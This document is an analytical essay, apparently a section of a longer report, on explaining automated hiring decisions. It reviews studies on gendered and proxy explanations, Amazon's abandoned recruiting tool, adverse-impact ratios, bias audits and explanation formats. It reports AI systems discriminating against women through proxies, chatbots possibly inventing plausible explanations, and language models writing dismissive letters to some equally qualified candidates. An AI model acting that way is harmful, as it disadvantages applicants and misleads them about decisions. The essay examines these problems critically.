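Privacy is another objection. A manager who sees the explanation could learn about the applicant's disability or religion without needing to know. The employer can avoid this by sending the sensitive part only to the applicant.

A truthful "sex had no effect on your result" can wrongly reassure people about a system that relies on proxies for sex. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that keeping sensitive attributes out of a model is neither necessary for fair decisions nor enough to ensure them. The employer should still say whether the system used sex, but not offer the answer as proof that the system treats women and men equally.

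### Experiments on what people notice

Schoeffer and colleagues tested how much the choice of attributes affects people's judgement of a system. They gave 600 people 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and asked them to decide whether each biography described a professor or a teacher. One group saw no explanation. The second saw highlighted words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". The third saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten".

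The highlights came from two models, but the researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answers, so both groups of participants judged the same recommendations. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six followed the gender stereotype, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the system's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.53 among those who saw job-relevant words highlighted.

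Neither kind of highlight helped participants find the mistakes, and they were right 57% to 59% of the time in all three groups. The highlights did change how unevenly the errors affected women and men. Without an explanation, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers and 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Gendered highlights halved the gap to 9.7 points, while job-relevant highlights widened it.

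*When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study, reports that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than those who saw job-relevant words. Their overrides were no more accurate, so the smaller gap did not come from better judgement. They suspected bias and moved more women up and more men down, whether or not the AI's recommendation was correct.

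These participants had a visible clue, but Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, examined what happens when the clue is a proxy. Their 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. The model used the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's college, sometimes a women's college, for others. The explanation was a chart showing how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant.

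The chart made participants more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but had no significant effect on how fair they thought the model was when it used the applicant's college. Some participants instead adopted the model's bias against the college, and one wrote of a women's college graduate, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." With either model, participants who saw the chart approved fewer women than those who did not, so even people who noticed the bias could be swayed by it.

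The researchers then told everyone that the model had approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women. They also showed some participants which colleges were associated with women. Participants who had the chart and both pieces of information became more aware of the unfairness and approved more women than before. However, their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had received neither the chart nor the extra information, so the group figures had apparently only undone the harm the chart had caused.

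Participants in both experiments were members of the public playing decision-makers. Goyal and colleagues also added invented genders and colleges to real loan records. A rejected applicant would probably read an explanation more suspiciously than these participants did, but would be at a disadvantage because each applicant sees only one case.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known example of proxies in recruitment comes from Amazon. The Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, Amazon built software to rate job candidates from one to five stars. It used 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

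By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing code in various languages.

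Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman argues that software trained to find CVs like those it learned from is almost certain to reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce. Amazon's tool did not need data on applicants' gender to discriminate against women.

Individual explanations would have exposed some of these proxies better than others. An applicant who learned that the word "women's" had lowered her rating by a star would have known what to complain about. A graduate of one of the colleges might have taken the lower rating as a judgement of the college's teaching. An applicant whose CV lacked "executed" could have been told to use stronger verbs, which would have been accurate and perhaps useful advice but would have given no hint of discrimination.

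Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but the programs could still have discriminated in other ways. After such a repair, those terms disappear from the explanations even if women's ratings have not improved, so checking for improvement requires a new comparison of men's and women's ratings.

Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The company told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is unknown how many applicants, if any, the tool affected.

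### When every explanation is true

Discrimination can remain hidden even if every explanation is complete and correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the system passes everyone with at least five years' continuous experience. Fifty men and 30 women pass. The employer tells each of the 70 rejected women that she lacks five years' continuous experience, which is true. If one of them asks the employer to rerun her application with the recorded sex changed, she fails again, because the system does not use sex.

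US practice is to divide the lower pass rate by the higher one, which here gives 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, counts as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure puts one group at a disadvantage. The employer would have needed to pass 40 women to reach 0.8.

No rejected woman can discover this from her own letter. Even all 70 letters together would not be enough, because they do not include the number of women who passed or any of the men's results. Changing the recorded sex on an application does not help either, because the career break is still there. A man with the same break would also have failed, but fewer men have had one.

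Group figures show the gap but not its cause. The individual reasons help identify the cause because they all point to the same rule, so the employer can check how many people that rule excludes because of the word "continuous".

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Five years or more without a break | 50 | 30 |
| Five years or more in total, with a break | 4 | 20 |
| Less than five years in total | 46 | 50 |

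If the employer counted total experience, 54 men and 50 women would pass, and the ratio would rise to 0.93. The employer might reply that a break makes people worse at the job. Settling that would require evidence about how people who have had breaks perform, which neither the letters nor the pass rates provide.

The ratio is also unreliable for small numbers. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is again 0.6. But if we picked eight of those 20 people at random, the split between men and women would be at least this uneven about 65% of the time. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass, the ratio is the same, but a split at least this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. An employer with few applicants therefore has to combine several rounds of hiring to get a reliable ratio.

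### Would applicants want to see group figures?

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested four styles of explanation. They wrote short stories about people whom a computer had turned down, for example for a loan, cheap car insurance or a promotion. Some stories listed the factors in the decision and their influence, some gave the changes that would have reversed the result, and some described a similar past case. The fourth style, "demographic", gave statistics on the outcomes of people in the same categories, such as age, gender or occupation.

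Several of the 19 people interviewed objected to judging a person by statistics about others. One complained that a demographic explanation (that 1.5% of women had had their bank accounts frozen) gave "no information you can do anything with".

The evidence against demographic explanations comes mainly from a few interviews, and two online experiments gave it less support. In one, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation, or none, for a series of cases, and the style made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. In the other, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person. Differences appeared there, but explanations citing a similar past case most consistently did badly.

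The interviewees were also right that "few people like you succeed" is a poor reason for rejecting somebody. The pass rates in our example are instead meant to let people check whether the system treats groups differently. They need the rates for both men and women to do this, so the 1.5% figure for women's bank accounts doesn't help without the figure for men.

An employer can keep the two purposes apart by giving the reason first and the comparison afterwards:

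> You did not pass because you have less than five years' continuous experience. Our software does not receive your sex, but career breaks are more common among women. Last year 50% of men and 30% of women passed this stage.

Someone other than the employer or the applicant usually has to make the comparison, because few employers would volunteer the last sentence and applicants may not ask for it. A rejected woman could take that sentence to a lawyer, and the US lawsuit accusing the vendor Workday of discriminatory screening gives employers another reason for caution. In the Australian survey of rejected applicants, nobody chose the successful person's gender as the one thing they wanted to know.

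### Combining reasons with bias audits

A bias audit compares a system's results across groups to find out whether it disadvantages any of them. The auditor needs to know applicants' sex, race or age, so an employer that never collects this information cannot easily do an audit. The employer can ask for it on a separate form and keep the answers away from recruiters and the scoring software.

The US government may soon collect less data on the sex and race of workers. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report this data each year to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. In July 2026 the agency voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement, as Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*.

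The reports count existing staff in ten broad job categories, so they cannot show how many applicants passed a particular test. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC has used them to set priorities and inform some investigations. Critics fear that the agency will lose an important way to find patterns of discrimination. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their staff.

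Federal agencies have also become less willing to act on group differences alone. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up cases based on "disparate impact", the legal term for a practice that harms one group more than others without any proven intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring. Employers can still compare pass rates themselves, but they face less risk of action from these agencies if they do not.

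Even an auditor with all the data can miss disparities between subgroups. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, and younger and older applicants also pass at equal rates. The ratios for sex and for age are both 1. Yet the system could have passed 30 of 50 older men and only 10 of 50 older women, with the reverse pattern among younger applicants. The auditor would have to compare combinations of characteristics to find this, and those groups soon become too small for reliable conclusions.

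The four-fifths mark can also miss large differences in rejection rates when most people pass. If 98% of men and 80% of women pass, the ratio is 0.82, which is above the mark, but women are ten times as likely to be rejected (20% versus 2%).

Comparing a model's results for women and men can't show whether it treats some women worse than others. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) examined models that guess occupations from biographies after researchers had adjusted them to treat the sexes more equally. Words such as "mom", "wife" and "husband" kept more influence under one kind of adjustment, while words such as "girls", "romance" and "daughter" kept more under another. An employer's model could pass equal shares of men and women while marking down the women whose CVs mention motherhood. An explanation that listed "mother" as a negative factor would give an auditor a reason to look for this.

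Auditors can use individual reasons more systematically by counting them. If a reason appears in far more women's rejections than men's, they know which rule to examine first. This works only if the employer has stored faithful reasons for everyone, including those who passed, because a fact that helped men can matter as much as one that hurt women.

Individual explanations are also better for finding mistakes that affect one person. Suppose the CV parser records four years' continuous experience for a woman who has six. She would notice the error as soon as she read the figure in her letter. No auditor would notice it from the pass rates, because correcting it would raise the women's rate in our example only from 30% to 31%.

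## Do words or pictures explain better?

An employer that has worked out the reasons for a score still has to decide how to present them. It could send the would-be technician from the earlier example a short paragraph:

> You scored 42, and we interview people who score 60 or more. You scored 20 points less than the average applicant, mainly because you do not have a licence (12 points). You also have less experience than average (6 points) and a slightly lower test result (2 points).

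A bar chart lets the reader compare the sizes:

| Fact | Points below the average applicant |
|---|---|
| Licence | ████████████ 12 |
| Experience | ██████ 6 |
| Test | ██ 2 |

The licence stands out at once in the bar chart, but readers have to know what the bars measure, and some might mistake the 2 for their test result. A table of the applicant's figures and the points for each takes longer to read, but the applicant can check the sums.

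Some job-matching systems use a graph, a diagram of dots joined by lines. One dot stands for the person, another for the vacancy, and those in between for skills or past jobs. Thicker lines mark the links that counted most. A graph can show indirect connections, for example that the person has worked as an administrator and that administrators often become secretaries. It suits our applicant badly, because there is no obvious way to show a missing licence in a diagram of links.

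In a conversation with a chatbot, the applicant types questions, such as how many points a licence is worth or why the employer counted only 4 years' experience. The answers have to come from the points table and the applicant's record, because a chatbot that invents plausible answers would be worse than a fixed letter.

### What candidates, recruiters and companies preferred

For *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev interviewed two job candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives. The interviewees saw text, bar charts and graphs that explained why a system had matched a person with a vacancy.

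Candidates and recruiters preferred text. Candidates found it simpler and more "personal". Recruiters found the pictures "math-heavy", and could reuse sentences from the text when recommending a match to a client. Company representatives preferred a simplified graph, and one thought that "the complex graph should be banned". The researchers attributed the difference in preferences to experience of reading charts rather than knowledge of AI, since one candidate knew a lot about AI and still preferred text.

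People liked the text even though it was poor. ChatGPT had written it from the graph, and the text repeated itself and referred to "user 4119" and "job 147542". Candidates wanted the salary, travel distance and minimum requirements at the top.

The bar chart did badly with all three groups, mainly because of what it showed. Many of its bars measured the importance of other vacancies and other candidates, which meant nothing to the participants. One candidate suggested showing the person's own skills instead, for example that knowing Excel mattered and being able to drive a truck did not. The technician's chart above shows the person's own skills, so the study is only weak evidence against that chart.

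*Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024), an overview of the group's work, reports that the company representatives also leaned towards text at first but came to prefer the graph after spending time with it. Someone who reviews matches every week can learn to read a graph, but an applicant has little reason to learn just to understand one rejection letter.

### Did the explanations help people decide?

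Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (*Creating Healthy Friction*, 2024) gave ten recruiters, ten company representatives and ten job candidates a task like their everyday work. The recruiters and company representatives picked the best of five candidates for a vacancy, while the job candidates picked the best of five vacancies for an imaginary job seeker. Everyone could use all three explanation formats. Each person did the task twice, once with real explanations and once with explanations that listed the same facts but assigned their importance at random.

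| Average result | Random importance | Real explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 3) | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Time taken | 366 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Transparency (1 to 10) | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 6.36 | 6.65 |

None of the differences was statistically significant in any group. Only seven people changed their choice between rounds, partly because they saw the same five options both times. The "correct" answer came from records of what had happened on a Chinese job platform, so some of the choices counted as wrong may have been reasonable.

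Candidates and recruiters again strongly preferred text, and three participants never looked at the pictures. Company representatives disagreed about the graph and often needed the text to understand it. The researchers had varied how important the explanations said a fact was, for example "somewhat important" in one version and "very important" in another, and text was the worst format for conveying this difference. Readers mostly missed it in the text, where they took the facts and weighed them for themselves. People who relied on the bar chart or graph noticed the difference more. Since everyone had all the formats, the study cannot show which of them leads to better decisions.

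Participants also found the explanations too generic. They wanted statements they could check against the CV, for example that the vacancy requires two years' experience and the candidate has it. Schellingerhout and colleagues recommend showing whether each fact counted for or against the match, because their display gave every fact a positive weight and some readers assumed every argument was favourable. A rejected technician who saw a thick line next to "test: 60 marks" could not tell whether the result had counted for or against them.

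### What HR managers understood

In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), Kalff and Simbeck tested 410 HR managers in Germany on a recruiting dashboard. They based it on a vendor's advertisement in which the top-ranked applicant had a lower skill match than those ranked below, with no explanation. All the managers first saw a plain version with the rank, name and skill match of three applicants, then a version with one extra column. For some managers, this column listed the features that mattered for each applicant, such as expected salary. For others, it gave counterfactuals, for example that five more years' experience would put the third applicant first. The rest saw the criteria that the model applied to everyone. All three columns used short text, so the experiment compares kinds of content rather than words with pictures.

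The managers rated the dashboards on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. The average rating rose from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals and from 2.85 to 3.11 with model criteria. All three increases were significant.

To test real understanding, Kalff and Simbeck asked the managers to judge five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", as yes, no or "you can't tell". Guessing would give 1.67 correct answers on average. The table shows the number of correct answers before and after the extra column appeared, grouped by AI literacy (the knowledge and skills people need to understand and question AI systems). Asterisks mark significant changes.

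| Extra column | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Model criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Adding model criteria to the dashboard lowered the scores of all three literacy groups, but managers with medium or high literacy rated the dashboard more favourably when it included the criteria. Managers with low literacy did not rate any of the versions with explanations significantly higher.

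The one large improvement may be partly due to chance. Everyone started with the same plain dashboard, and the high-literacy managers who were later shown important features had the lowest score of any group on it, so some of their gain could be a return to a more typical score.

The literacy scores also came from managers rating themselves on, for example, how well they could explain how AI applications make decisions. Those who rated themselves highest did worst on the plain dashboard in all three parts of the experiment, and Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence.

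These managers were users of the system, not people affected by it. They had to compare three strangers, whereas an applicant has one result to understand and knows their own career. A counterfactual that confuses a manager studying a ranking may still help an applicant who wants to know what to change. But asking applicants only whether an explanation was clear may mislead employers, since the managers' ratings and test scores often moved in opposite directions.

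### Format can change opinions

In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked people in the United States whether an algorithm should use certain facts to predict loan repayment or reoffending. About half of the 75 people in the analysis saw the data as scatterplots, in which each dot is a person, and the rest read text summaries. Text made people more willing to include a fact overall, but less willing to include demographic facts such as age. On average, participants rated the fairness of facts they would include at 77 out of 100 and of those they would exclude at 25, so the format probably affected how fair the facts seemed. Participants who were better at reading graphs gave lower fairness ratings. One participant called the scatterplots "incredibly difficult for me to decipher".

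Bar charts are easier to read, but they can draw attention away from unequal treatment. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), 1,326 people chose repeatedly between two investment models. One paid men and women equally, while the other paid more on average but favoured one sex. Participants chose the equal model more often when the figures were in text than when they were in bar charts. The researchers had expected this, because numbers make it easier to work out a difference, while bars draw the eye to the largest value. An employer that publishes its pass rates might therefore do better to write "50% of men and 30% of women passed" than to draw two bars, though the experiment wasn't about hiring.

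### Explanations from language models

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol explain seven charts in words, and 128 people rated each chart with and without the text. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

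The researchers did not test whether participants really understood more. The text also included reasons to trust the systems, because GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a chart that marked faults on a circuit board, the model wrote that such charts had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. Someone could trust the system more after reading this and still be unable to read the chart.

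The chart that people felt they understood best was itself close to text. It highlighted the words in a biography that had led a model to predict the person's job. An employer could similarly highlight the relevant lines on an applicant's CV, but this would not show what was missing from the CV.

Explaining AI decisions through conversation has helped less than its supporters hoped. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications with an AI system's advice. Some used a dashboard of explanations, and others got the same kinds of explanation by asking questions, such as what minimum change would reverse the prediction. Conversation slightly improved understanding and trust. But both groups relied too much on the AI's advice, and adding a language model to the conversation made this worse. The researchers suspect that explanations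 made people overestimate how well they understood the system. A rejected job applicant might accept a mistaken decision because a chatbot explained it fluently.

A page of questions and answers may work as well as a chat assistant. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, compared the two using a deliberately weak model that predicted bicycle rentals. The 42 participants later took a test without help. On average they answered about 48% of the questions about the model correctly, when guessing would have given 20%, and the two groups did not differ significantly. However, participants made only modest use of either kind of help, and a study this small could detect only a large difference.

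Job seekers seem to like conversation. In *Let's Get You Hired*, they rated a system that discussed hiring decisions as fairer than the conventional hiring they had experienced, and they liked its constructive feedback. But they were comparing a demonstration with memories of real applications.

If a language model writes each letter from scratch, some applicants may get better explanations than others. Veldanda gives the example of a system that rejects two equally qualified candidates. One gets a careful account of the missing experience and an invitation to apply again, and the other gets a single dismissive sentence. An employer can avoid this by using a fixed template, or check for unequal treatment by comparing the length and tone of letters to different groups.

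### Length, language and disability

The candidates in the first Maastricht study wanted a few short paragraphs at most. One recruiter wanted plenty to talk about on the phone, while the other thought three paragraphs of three sentences each would be fine. Schellingerhout and colleagues suggest a short text that readers can expand.

Candidates also complained of difficult language, which even short texts can contain. "The absence of the requisite certification adversely affected your suitability" is only ten words, but "You got no points for a licence because you do not have one" is easier to read.

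These studies offer little guidance on translation. Truss and colleagues and Gaba and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers, and the participants in the second Maastricht study read Dutch as their native language. In French, "licence" is also the name of a three-year university degree, so a careless translation could lead our technician to believe that a degree is required. A person can check the translation of a template once, whereas letters that a language model writes individually would each need checking.

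In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 studies and found that disabled users were also rarely included and that most explanations relied on sight. In their own preliminary tests, people who did not rely on sight found simplified explanations easier to understand than detailed ones.

*The Perceptual Gap* (2026) points out that language can be printed, spoken or written in braille, which makes text easier to adapt than a picture. But the employer has to send real text, because a screen reader, which reads a page aloud, may get nothing from an image of a chart. *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) calls for explanations that work with screen readers, and mentions adapting content for people with low vision, colour blindness or dyslexia. For instance, a chart that shows helpful facts in green and harmful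 ones in red also needs plus and minus signs.

Chatbots that explain results raise similar problems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends that evaluations of AI interviews cover accommodation for disability and language variation, and these chatbots need the same check. Some laws, including Colorado's, also regulate the form of notices.

### A notice for applicants

For most applicants, the evidence favours a short, structured text with the result at the top. Our employer could write:

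> You scored 42. We interview applicants who score 60 or more, so we won't invite you to an interview. You got 0 points out of 20 for a licence because we did not find one on your CV. You got 12 points for experience because we counted 4 years, at 3 points a year. You got 30 points out of 50 for the test because your mark was 60 out of 100. With a licence, you would have scored 62. If we have any of these facts wrong, or you would like a person to reconsider your application, you can reply to this email.

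The letter gives points because the Maastricht participants overlooked the difference between "somewhat" and "very" important. That study did not test numbers in text, so the points may not solve the problem for everyone. The employer could add a bar chart below the text for readers who want one, with the values written beside the bars.

Before sending the letter to real applicants, the employer should test it on a few people, including someone who uses a screen reader and someone reading in a second language. The employer should ask them how many years' experience it counted and whether the applicant would have passed with a licence. If they get the answers wrong, the employer should rewrite the letter, even if they all call it clear.

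## Do explanations make people judge AI decisions as fairer?

Many people think it unfair for software to choose between job applicants, even when they are the ones chosen. *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with people who do small paid tasks online. In the first, 249 participants imagined applying for a job, learned who would screen the CVs, and rated the fairness of the process from 0 to 10. The average rating was 7.95 when the hiring manager screened the CVs alone and 3.79 when an algorithm did. When an algorithm assisted the manager, the average was 4.97, much closer to the rating for the algorithm alone than to the rating for the manager alone.

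In the second experiment, participants also learned whether they had been shortlisted. Those shortlisted by the algorithm rated the fairness of the process at 5.11, compared with 7.30 for those shortlisted by the manager. Participants rejected by the manager found the process about as fair as those shortlisted by the algorithm did.

Researchers call this preference for human decision-makers algorithm aversion. One likely cause is that applicants doubt whether software can recognise what is distinctive about them. In the third experiment, this doubt accounted for 31% to 48% of the fairness gap, depending on the statistical method. But the researchers only measured the doubt and did not vary it, so something else could have caused both the doubt and the low ratings. In the fourth experiment, some participants read that the screener understood the nuances of a CV and drew on information about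 existing employees. This text improved opinions of the algorithm but worsened opinions of the manager, and the difference between the two effects was not quite statistically significant.

Other researchers have found no aversion to AI selection. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), a paper from the University of Graz in Austria, lists two studies in which people thought human and AI selection equally fair, and three in which they thought AI assessment of interviews or CVs fairer. In one of these three, rejected applicants assumed that AI was more objective than a recruiter and that it relied mainly on facts relevant to the job. The findings may differ partly because of the task, since people accept software more readily for processing figures than for judging charisma or social skills.

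### Four versions of one rejection

The Graz researchers tested whether giving a reason reduces the aversion. They asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine being Ms or Mr Huber, who had applied to be a senior marketing manager and received a rejection email after a somewhat unpleasant selection process. For about half of them, an AI chatbot had conducted the interview and chosen who went through to the next round, while for the others a human recruiter had done both.

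Half of each group received no explanation. The other half learned that the top candidates had at least 15 years' experience in the field and had also worked in senior management and the industry. Everyone then rated statements such as "I feel the selection process was fair" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (fully agree).

| Average rating (1 to 5) | AI, no reason | AI, reason | Human, no reason | Human, reason |
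|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Fairness of the process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Personal treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Willingness to recommend the employer | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

Giving the reason raised all four ratings of the AI, and its outcome then seemed as fair as an unexplained decision by a recruiter. The rise from 1.86 to 2.18 is a little under half a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a moderate effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites another study in which explanations significantly narrowed the gap between automated and human decisions.

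Yet every average in the table is below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so respondents generally disagreed that the rejection was fair. Giving a reason made them disagree less strongly. The story probably kept the ratings low, since it mentioned interview questions that felt too personal.

The estimated benefit of giving a reason was smaller for human recruiters than for AI, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The difference was 0.264 points for outcome fairness (p = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in a thousand experiments) and 0.324 points for personal treatment (p = 0.009). The differences for process fairness (0.194 points, p = 0.142) and recommendation (0.193 points, p = 0.181) were not significant, yet the researchers counted their predictions for these two ratings as supported.

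It also concludes that AI that gave a reason scored higher than a recruiter who gave none on personal treatment and recommendation. The differences were only 0.15 and 0.11 points, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that neither is statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that giving a reason brought AI roughly level with a recruiter who gave none.

Age also had a large effect in the AI scenarios. The process rating fell by about 0.015 points with each additional year of age, so a 55-year-old would rate the process about 0.45 points lower than a 25-year-old. That difference is slightly larger than the 0.40 points that giving a reason added. Age made no significant difference when a human recruiter decided. Women gave lower ratings than men overall. An employer that looks only at the average could therefore miss groups who remain much less convinced.

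### Why some reasons work better than others

The Graz experiment adapts the rejection letters that Gilliland and colleagues tested in 2001. Their work is based on fairness theory, which Langer and colleagues also used. Under this theory, people consider whether the employer could have acted differently, whether it should have, and how easily they can imagine a better result. Describing the successful candidate makes it harder for rejected applicants to imagine getting the job. Mentioning a hiring freeze implies that the employer could not have hired anyone, and defending the selection method implies that the employer acted as it should have.

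Romero (2004), in *The impact of explanations in rejection letters on perceptions of fairness*, describes the three studies. In the first, volunteers from a jury pool imagined applying for a job. Describing the successful candidate raised their ratings of the outcome, the process and their personal treatment, but defending the selection method on its own had no effect. In the third study, with business students, giving any two of the three reasons made the outcome and treatment seem fairer than giving one, but adding the third didn't make them seem any fairer.

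The second study involved 254 real applicants for a post that a university had put on hold for budget reasons. Those who learned about the hiring freeze thought the process fairer than those who received the standard letter, and were more than twice as likely to apply again. They may also have had a practical reason to reapply, since a freeze suggests that the post could reopen and doesn't imply that they were too weak to get it.

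The Graz researchers tested only the description of successful candidates. *Rejected by an AI?* reports that Fleiß and colleagues (2024) found that explanations work best when they compare the applicant with other candidates on objective criteria. For the applicant for the technician job in the earlier examples, such an explanation might be "Everyone we are interviewing has a licence." The applicant can see why they were rejected, but an employer can honestly send this sentence only if it is true and the licence mattered to the decision.

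### Does an explanation make the employer more attractive?

Employers may care more about whether good people still want to work for them than about fairness ratings. *Explainable AI Interviews and Organizational Attractiveness* (2026) surveyed 196 people in eastern China, who read a scenario in which AI screened their CV and scored a recorded interview. Those who found it easier to understand how the AI interviewer worked also tended to find the employer more attractive. The correlation was 0.31, which means the two ratings share about 10% of their variation.

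The paper suggests that understandable AI may have this effect by making the employer seem supportive or innovative. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived innovativeness accounted for about 73% of the indirect effect. If that is right, applicants may be responding mainly to a modern image, which an employer can have without selecting people fairly. The link between understandable AI and feeling supported was weaker among people who were anxious about using AI.

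However, the study cannot establish that a better explanation would attract anyone, because the researchers did not give different people different explanations. Someone might say that the AI is easy to understand, that the company is innovative and that they would like to work there simply because they enjoy technology. When Langer and colleagues randomly varied how much they told students about an automated interview, the extra information did not make the employer significantly more attractive.

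### When the decision stays the same

One objection to all these results is that an explanation can improve people's opinion of a decision without improving the decision. The Graz experiment changed only the letter, not the selection. The employer described earlier passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women because it requires continuous experience. If it starts giving every rejected woman a courteous and truthful reason, its fairness ratings may rise, but it will still pass only 30 of 100 women.

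The Graz paper recommends explanations to reduce aversion to AI, and suggests using fairness questionnaires like its own to help certify AI systems. A certifier that relied on such ratings might approve a discriminatory system because its letters to applicants were good. The questionnaires can measure how applicants feel about a system, but a certifier would also need pass rates and evidence that the system's scores predict performance.

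People's ideas of a fair algorithm can also be mistaken. Brookings' *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* reports that people judge hiring algorithms most favourably when they leave out protected characteristics, an approach called "fairness through unawareness". People were also more motivated to apply to companies that did this. The continuous-experience rule would meet that standard.

In the Graz study, the reason described the successful candidates but did not explain how the AI or the recruiter had chosen them. The process rating for AI still rose from 1.70 to 2.10. Respondents seem to have formed a general impression of the employer and applied it to every question. Romero's survey of real rejected applicants also suggests this, with a correlation of 0.85 between ratings of the outcome and of the process.

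Even a reason that gives no information about a decision can change behaviour. Bapna and colleagues worked with a staffing company in India that sent each of 7,837 rejected applicants one of three text messages, chosen at random. One message said that the selected candidates were "closer matches", another said that they were "better qualified", and the third gave no reason. The wording was therefore unrelated to why any particular applicant was rejected.

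Within two months, 10.8% of the women who had read "closer matches" applied for another job through the company, compared with 6.7% of those who had read "better qualified" and 7.3% of those who had received no reason. Men's rates were between 12.0% and 12.9% whichever message they got. According to the abstract, the message without a reason also nearly closed the gap between women and men, but these figures show that only "closer matches" did so. The result is based on small numbers, as about 50 women applied again in the "closer matches" group and between 30 and 40 in each of the others.

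The researchers asked 100 other people to describe their feelings about an employer that sent each message. Respondents often found "better qualified" demeaning and the message without a reason vague, but they thought "closer matches" was polite. The polite wording could therefore have encouraged women to apply again, although it gave them no information they could use to improve or to check the decision.

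People can trust explanations with false details almost as much as real ones, as they did with the randomly weighted explanations in the Maastricht experiment. An employer can also influence opinions by talking about AI in general. Hunkenschroer and Lütge, in *AIRES 2021 Research Conference* (2021), report that how an employer presents its use of AI, including what it says about human bias, significantly affects how fair the selection seems. An employer could say such things without having checked its own system for bias.

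Explanations can also make a system look worse. When Schoeffer and colleagues highlighted gendered words that a model had used, people rated the system as much less fair. An employer that chose explanations by their fairness ratings would drop explanations like these. A better experiment would show people both sound and unsound decisions and test whether the explanation helps them rate the sound ones higher. If it raises both ratings equally, it has made people more contented without helping them distinguish sound decisions from unsound ones.

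### Is an explanation worth giving anyway?

A defender of explanations can reply that giving one is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the decision. If giving reasons is part of interactional justice, an employer that truthfully tells applicants why it rejected them has treated them better, whatever they think of the result. The rise in the personal treatment rating from 1.69 to 2.21 would then reflect a real improvement in treatment.

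Information can also give people good reason to think better of the outcome. If Ms Huber has eight years' experience and learns that her rivals had at least 15, she has evidence that the employer made a reasonable choice. But she hasn't learned whether the chatbot asked everyone the same questions, so the explanation gives her no similar reason to think better of the process.

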